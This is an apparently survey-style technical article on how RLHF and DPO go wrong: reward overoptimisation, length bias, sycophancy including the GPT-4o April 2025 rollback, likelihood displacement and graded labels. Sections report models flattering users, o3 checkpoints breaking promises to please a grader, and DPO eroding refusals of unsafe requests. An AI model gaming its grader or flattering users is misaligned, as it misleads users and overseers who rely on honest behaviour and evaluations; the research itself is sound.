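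Running several reward models also takes a lot of computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three output layers, each giving its own score. This network reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models.

### Labelling the new answers

Collecting labels on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model directly addresses the change in distribution. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting training over the same total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final reward by βd log k. In the earlier example, two stages would add 0.77 to the gain of 1.11. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. Retraining also does not reduce the random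 errors described earlier.

Developers can also adapt the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy's internal activations were very different on overoptimised answers than on normal ones, so the paper's method feeds those activations to the reward model and updates it as the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on drift with changes to the reward, because neither is enough alone.

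### Length

The increase in answer length is the easiest of these effects to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: answers to general questions with human preferences (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by votes (Stack Exchange), and conversations with machine-made preferences (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the team compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

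Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model. The judges may favour length, but that cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer WebGPT answers that won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length under a KL penalty leads to more descriptive answers, since repetition alone would move the policy too far from the reference model.

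The labels favoured length only mildly, with the longer answer preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack Exchange pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models exaggerated this preference, and on WebGPT the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Most pairs were so hard to learn that the reward model's predictions stayed close to 50/50. The few pairs it predicted confidently tended to be those where the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer.

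The team tried many corrections. The table gives the average answer length in tokens for some of them, followed by the win rate against ordinary PPO. Dashes mark runs without a usable result.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty in the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Pairs balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |

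Balancing the preference pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones worked very well on Stack Exchange. The answers became shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, however, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because it could learn little from those labels besides length. On RLCD, the scores stayed strongly correlated with length even after balancing.

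### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer sycophantic answers, which tell users what they already believe. Even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would favour these answers, so overoptimisation is not the only cause of sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict the raters' choices. The model was right on 71% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance that raters would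 prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

The team then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so more labels from the same kind of rater would not necessarily fix the problem.

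Optimising against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some kinds decreased when the team took the best of up to 32 answers. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, though it had done both to some extent beforehand. In another test, the team told a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers.

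*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after pretraining but present in every later version, including those from the supervised fine-tuning stage. Preference training therefore cannot be the only cause.

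### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product came from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

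OpenAI trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on several reward signals. For this one, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

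The tests before release did not stop the update. Scores on OpenAI's internal evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had gone into the reward. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

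This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment showing how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The ratings differ from ordinary preference labels in a way that could encourage flattery, because ChatGPT users rate answers to their own messages, while Sharma and colleagues' raters judged answers to other people's misconceptions.

### When an accurate reward model barely helps

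Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences between the scores of the policy's own answers. Suppose a reward model gives the policy's typical answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and gives −1 to nonsense that the policy never writes. The reward model may rank every answer correctly, but the differences the policy learns from are tiny.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the minimum training time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance in the reward model's scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

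They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained some reward models on response pairs written by the policy and others on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a version of the true reward with its scores squeezed together but their ranking unchanged. They normalised all the scores to a common scale.

| Reward model | Score variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
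|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on a half-and-half mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Accuracy mattered more later, when gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. High variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but that model was inaccurate and did not give the best policy.

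The best choice of reward model also depended on the policy, because answers that are typical of one policy may be rare for another. A ranking of reward models on a fixed benchmark can therefore mislead developers. Labelling the policy's own answers helps here, as it does with overoptimisation. In the table, it doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 7 points, but lowered accuracy on other answers. GRPO also enlarges small differences in reward, including noise, because it divides by the standard deviation. None of this affects best-of-n, which depends only on which answer ranks highest.

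### Models that learn what their grader wants

In the experiments so far, a policy can end up with overrated answers without representing what is scoring it. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for something close to this deliberate manipulation in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

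When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves just like one trying to do what the developers want. To tell these apart, the team fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred completing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

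| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also followed the grader's supposed coding-style preferences more often, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the documents instead set users against developers and didn't mention a grader. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

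These results are only indirect evidence about learned reward models. The o3 run trained capabilities rather than human preferences, so it doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. But Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as one kind of grader. If RLHF did teach a policy to anticipate its reward model's judgements, the policy could seek out the reward model's errors rather than exploit them unintentionally, and curves fitted to the weaker models of 2022 might underestimate how quickly quality falls.

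## How does DPO go wrong?

DPO can make a policy worse even though it has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. Its loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both responses less probable, which shifts probability to answers that no rater compared. This is called *likelihood displacement*. It often does little harm, because the probability goes to other good answers. In one experiment, however, training a model to refuse dangerous requests cut its refusal rate by more than half. Long DPO training can also lower the quality of answers, much as overoptimisation does in RLHF. Several changes to the loss reduce displacement, but there is less evidence that they improve answers.

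### The loss fixes only a gap

In the earlier example of a DPO update, the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 2 since the start of training and the rejected response's had fallen by 3. With β = 0.1, the gap in implicit reward was 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss was 0.47. Suppose instead that the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected response's by 7. The gap between the changes is still 5, so the loss is still 0.47, but the chosen response is now 7.4 times less probable than at the start instead of 7.4 times more probable. Since probabilities add up to 1, other responses gain whatever these two lose, and the loss has no term that controls which ones.

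It may seem odd that the chosen response can fall when every update pushes it up. The reason is that both responses depend on the same parameters. Let a and b be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. DPO moves the parameters in the direction a − b, and for a small step the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to

a · (a − b) = |a|² − a · b

Suppose the chosen response's log-probability has gradient a = (1, 0) and the rejected response's has gradient b = (2, 1). A step along a − b changes the chosen log-probability by a · (a − b) = 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one by b · (a − b) = 2 − 5 = −3, so the gap grows by 2 even though both fall. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

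### Training "No" over "Never"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier work had blamed it on limited model capacity, on interactions between many training examples or tokens, or on the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. To test whether any of these is necessary, the team ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

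| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

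Some of these shifts are harmless, such as one between "Yes" with and without a space in front, which are different tokens but the same answer to a user. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* when they are much worse. Here the catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never". Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the preliminary fine-tuning.

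### Why similar answers cause it

At each position in the text, a language model has an internal state, which is a list of numbers. It also has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product of the state and a token's vector is that token's raw score, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. When the answers are single tokens, DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The raw score rises most for the tokens whose vectors align best with that difference.

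Take invented vectors in which the first number represents disagreement and the second represents how common the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1.5), and one step in that direction has these effects:

| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (−1, 1) |
| Change in raw score | +1 | −1.5 | +2 |
| Probability before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.755 | 0.004 | 0.241 |

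The subtraction cancels the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share. The remaining direction mostly favours common words, and "Yes" fits it better than "No" does. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen twelvefold, so the DPO loss has fallen, but "Yes" has become more than twice as probable. Real vectors have far more dimensions, and Razin and colleagues found that the difference vector often had a large component unrelated to the chosen token.

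For longer responses, the internal states matter too. Let S₊ be the sum of the states over the positions of the chosen response and S₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − |S₊|²

The score has the same form as the condition above for a falling log-probability, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a large fall in the chosen response's log-probability. If S₊ = (3, 1) and S₋ = (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If S₋ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4.

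The score needed testing because its derivation treats the states as freely adjustable and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1. The team ranked the pairs in a dataset by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher the group's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, for every model tested. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

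### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal, and refusals were marked as preferred. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model determined which was preferred.

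DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal, such as keeping the models helpful, that could explain the drop.

The models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. As in the "No" and "Never" case, probability moved from one way of refusing to compliance. Each model generated its own training responses, so sampling from the policy does not prevent displacement if both samples do much the same thing.

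Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. The team adjusted the score for length because, in current models, the states of different responses nearly always point in broadly similar directions. A longer rejected response therefore raises the plain score, and filtering by the plain score would leave mostly pairs in which the chosen response is longer. DPO on another set of responses, written by many models and labelled by people, did not cause displacement, so a better-chosen dataset may make such heavy filtering unnecessary.

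### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also start with a rejected response that was already improbable. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that lowering an improbable token's score can take probability from almost every other token and give it to the most probable one. They call this the *squeezing effect*.

It follows from how softmax probabilities respond to a gradient step. Lowering one token's log-probability changes its own raw score by its probability minus 1, times the step size, and raises every other token's score by that token's probability times the step size. Tokens that are already probable therefore gain the most. With a step size of 1:

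| | Most probable token | Acceptable token | Another token | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Change in raw score | +0.70 | +0.15 | +0.14 | −0.99 |
| After | 0.806 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability fell by less than 0.01, but the most probable token's rose by more than 0.10. Nearly all of that gain came from the two tokens that the update was not meant to affect.

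DPO also pushes the chosen response up. This would cancel the downward push's effect on the other tokens if both pushes acted on the same position and every score could move freely. But once the two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the pushes act in different contexts. Ren and Sutherland's guarantee covers only a single downward push, and they note that the behaviour of full responses is more complicated.

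Ren and Sutherland's experiments fit this explanation. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probabilities the models assigned to various responses, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers. All of these probabilities fell during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most probable next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them makes repeated phrases more likely.

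Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is very improbable, which is common when another model wrote it. Responses sampled from the current policy are usually more probable, which may partly explain why online DPO does better. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO and methods for making models forget information also lower the probability of some responses, so squeezing is not unique to DPO. However, GRPO does this to responses the policy has just written.

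### Probability on answers that nobody labelled

Xu and colleagues studied the same weakness by comparing the policies each method can produce. They proved that if RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs and optimises it exactly, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss. This follows from the derivation of DPO, since the best policy for a reward function has an implicit reward that fits the labels equally well. According to the theorem, RLHF could never produce some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

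The proof of the second part is the counter-example mentioned earlier, which has three responses and a single label, that A is better than B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B. Any policy with b = 0 and a > 0 minimises this loss, whatever probability it gives C. But RLHF's best policy gives C zero probability, because it multiplies each reference probability by a factor and C's reference probability is zero.

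A real language model gives every response some probability, however tiny, so the zero is unrealistic. The second part of the theorem depends on it. If C's reference probability is 0.01, and A and B share the rest equally, a policy that gives C 0.9 and A 0.1 is the best policy for a reward function that scores C higher than A by

β × [log(0.9 / 0.01) − log(0.1 / 0.495)] = 6.1β

With β = 0.1, a reward-model error of only 0.61 could produce this gap. Even if C's reference probability were one in ten billion, an error of about 2.5 would be enough. So unless that probability is exactly zero, RLHF can fail in the same way, and only experiments can show whether DPO does so more often.

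Xu and colleagues ran a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23, which shows that the drift doesn't require a zero probability, though it was much milder than in the counter-example. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled responses, but PPO's KL penalty limited the damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran another small experiment, training a network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. Both sequences became less probable, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

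Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a reason for this. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty is the sum of t log t over all possible responses, each weighted by its reference probability. They proved that DPO's derivation gives exactly the same loss if the sum covers only the labelled responses. The full sum can never be negative, but t log t is negative when t is between 0 and 1, and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. With the partial sum, the policy can therefore make the penalty negative by making labelled responses less probable. If some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high as those of the labelled responses, the best policy cuts each labelled response to about 37% of its reference probability or less. Like the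 theorem of Xu and colleagues, this result describes optimal solutions, not the path training takes.

### When the data do not match the starting model

The gap between the labelled responses and what the model would write also matters in practice. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then trained it with DPO on a safety dataset whose responses came from elsewhere. DPO raised the share of the model's responses that were safe from 41.6% to only 55.4%. When they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses from the safety dataset, 71.8% were safe after DPO, and helpfulness improved too. The extra fine-tuning also taught safe behaviour directly, so a closer match between model and data may explain only part of the gain.

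Iterative DPO, which trains on fresh responses, reached a safety rate of 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Helpfulness did not recover over the four rounds.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

More DPO training can make a model worse, even when the data suit it. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses, including DPO's. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell, as true quality does in RLHF. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data. The smallest model moved furthest and began to decline almost immediately.

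The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also matched these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula, so the data don't single theirs out.

For a given model size, neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on labelled pairs, both commonly tracked during training, indicated which policy wrote better summaries. This fits He and colleagues' finding that preference accuracy can keep rising while the win rate falls.

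DPO, like reward models, can exaggerate features of the labels, for example their mild preference for longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues report that Park and colleagues found in 2024 that answers kept getting longer during DPO even after their win rate stopped improving.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a sampled answer predicted its implicit reward. Length was most predictive in the smallest model and under tight KL limits. They suggest that a policy with little capacity to change relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad. Adding a length correction to the loss improved length-adjusted win rates, but quality still declined with further training, so DPO had overoptimised more than length.

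### When displacement is harmless

A drop in the chosen response's probability can be a sign that training is working. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the best policy with β = 1 gave them 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. If a rater compares A with C, A is the chosen response, but its probability should still fall from 0.50 to 0.36 because B is better than both.

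There is also a more general reason to expect a fall. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If it then produces responses with the same distribution as the chosen ones, the average change in their log-probability is

average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over y sampled from π_ref = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the policy lowers this average. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less probable, and fell only after that probability had dropped a lot, so some displacement was part of the improvement.

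The harm from displacement depends on which answers gain probability. A request for a summary has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success at general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there. Displacement is riskier when a model is being trained to refuse dangerous requests, because the main alternative to refusing is complying.

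### What the repairs change

The most direct fix is to add a supervised fine-tuning term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response probable. In the first example, the chosen log-probability was −118 after a rise of 2, and would have been −122 after a fall of 2. Adding 0.01 times the negative log-probability to the loss makes it 0.04 higher in the second case, so the two are no longer equivalent. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised refusal rates further.

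DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only if the chosen response's probability falls below its reference value. The penalty subtracts λ times the fall in log-probability from the gap between the log-ratios. With λ = 5 and β = 0.1, if the chosen response's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected response's falls by 3, the loss is 0.47, the same as in DPO. If they fall by 2 and 7, the adjusted gap is 5 − 10 = −5, and the loss is 0.97 instead of DPO's 0.47.

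Filtering discards pairs that may still carry information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and introducing them in a planned order. Its method, MixDPO, outperformed DPO-Positive and DPO with a fine-tuning term when used to train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also keep pairs with similar responses, but they don't compute a gradient from them. They make small random changes to the model, check which ones make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update.

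SimPO stops a response from having more influence just because it is longer, by replacing its total log-probability with its average per token. It also drops the reference model and requires the chosen response's average to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. But the loss still depends only on the difference between the two averages, so both can fall together. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SimPO, DPO and its own method on models that process both images and text, and only its own method reversed the fall in the chosen responses' implicit reward. That method weakens the downward push on the rejected response once the gap between the two responses reaches a target that depends on their lengths.

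Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence itself. Their method, SquaredPO, uses ½(log t)² instead of t log t. This function is lowest at t = 1, so the partial penalty no longer favours making labelled responses less probable. The function is nonconvex, meaning it does not curve upward everywhere, but they prove that a DPO-style derivation still works. In the resulting loss, each log-ratio is divided by t, so a response's effective β grows as its probability falls. With β = 0.1, DPO needs a log-ratio gap of 15 to reach a reward gap of 1.5. SquaredPO reaches the same reward gap when the rejected response's log-probability falls by about 2 and the chosen response's stays the same, so there is much less need to push the rejected response's probability toward zero.

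The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its summaries were barely better than the starting model's. The probability of chosen responses still fell, though less than under DPO. The team used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so it might do better with tuning.

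*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) targets squeezing by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1. In one version, the gate depends on the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. When that mean is 0.20, the gate is about 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. When it is 0.05, the gate is about 0.08 and training barely pushes the rejected response down. The paper compares gating with other fixes on Pythia-410M, trained on HH-RLHF. The table shows changes in log-probability since the start of preference training.

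| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The second row is a remedy from Ren and Sutherland. They fine-tuned the model on rejected as well as chosen responses so that the rejected ones would be less improbable when DPO began. In their own experiments, ChatGPT preferred the resulting answers to those from the usual procedure 69% of the time after four passes of DPO, and Claude 3 did so 60% of the time. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, the remedy reduced the damage to unrelated responses but did not help the chosen ones. Cal-DPO, which ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets, did almost as well as the gate.

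How much a repair can help depends on the model. On the same dataset, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Gating raised this log-probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. Their evidence on the quality of the answers is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts.

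## What does a binary preference label leave out, and do graded labels restore it?

DPO's loss controls only the gap between two responses, and a binary label records only which one the rater preferred. The label leaves out how much better that response was, which part of it made the difference, and why. Graded labels, such as "slightly better" or a score out of ten, restore only the information about how much better it was. They give training a finite target, and in several experiments they produced better models than binary labels. But the gains are often small, and in a 2026 test on human ratings, one of the main methods for using graded labels did worse than plain DPO.

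### One false sentence

Suppose a user asks for a history of the Apollo programme and gets two answers, each with 20 sentences of about 20 tokens. Answer A is clearer but dates the first Moon landing to 1968 instead of 1969. Answer B is correct throughout, and the rater picks B.

The label doesn't record that B was only slightly better, that A's fault lay in one sentence, or that the fault was a factual error. DPO's update lowers the log-probability of all of A, including about 380 tokens of acceptable text along with the 20 in the false sentence. A reward model has a similar problem, because any feature that distinguishes B from A explains the choice equally well. If B uses bullet points and A doesn't, the reward model may learn to favour bullet points. Only comparing many pairs can show what the raters cared about.

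However long the answers are, a binary label carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. At that rate, if both choices are equally common overall, one labeller's choice gives only about 0.16 bits of information about another's. A seven-point scale can carry up to 2.8 bits (log₂ 7), and a good-or-bad mark on each of 20 sentences can carry up to 20 bits, though noise lowers these figures too.

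Binary labels contribute to only some of the failures of RLHF and DPO:

| Failure | Does the binary label help cause it? |
|---|---|
| Reward models overvalue length | Yes, because it doesn't record why an answer won |
| DPO keeps widening gaps that are already large enough | Yes, because it sets no size for the gap |
| Likelihood displacement | Partly: near-equal pairs get the same push as clear ones, but the loss also lets both probabilities fall |
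| Overoptimisation | Partly: better labels can reduce the reward model's errors, but the policy still moves away from the labelled answers |
| Sycophancy | Partly: a stated reason might expose it, but a rater who is fooled will also misjudge the degree |
| Training on stale responses | No |
| The implicit reward depends on exact wording | No |

### Why a certain label asks for an infinite gap

The usual loss treats each choice as certain, but the Bradley-Terry model gives a choice a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty has no effect when the gap is infinite. Under the best policy, the odds of the rejected response over the chosen one are their odds under the reference model times exp(−gap/β), which is zero for any β if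 the gap is infinite.

This can happen even when raters disagree. If 80% of raters would choose A, the correct reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. But a single label always looks unanimous, and even three labels would all favour A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Real training stops before any gap becomes infinite, and conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel out because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF benefits more from such limits than DPO does. In practice, the reward model underfits the labels, which keeps the rewards finite and the policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

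RLHF, DPO and *identity preference optimisation* (IPO) can all be described as maximising the average of Ψ(q) minus a KL penalty, where q is the probability that raters prefer the policy's response to one from the model that wrote the training data. In RLHF and DPO, Ψ(q) is log(q / (1 − q)), which has no upper limit. Raising q from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to Ψ(q), about the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead. Since q cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty still restrains the policy even when every label agrees.

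*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss for a labelled pair as

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is the KL coefficient and h is the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected responses. To see where the target comes from, take two responses that are equally common in the data, one of which always wins. Against a random draw from the data, the winner meets itself half the time, which counts as half a win, so its average is 0.75. The loser's average is 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by τ gives 1/(2τ).

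With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. The log-ratio gap in the earlier example of a DPO update was also 5, so IPO would not change it, and would reduce it if it grew to 6. At a gap of 5, DPO would still give the pair a weight of 0.38 and keep widening the gap.

IPO stops the gap from growing without limit, but it sets the same target for every pair, whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better. It can reflect how strong a preference is only through repeated labels on the same pair. With a target of 5, if 80% of the labels on a pair favour A, the best value of h is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

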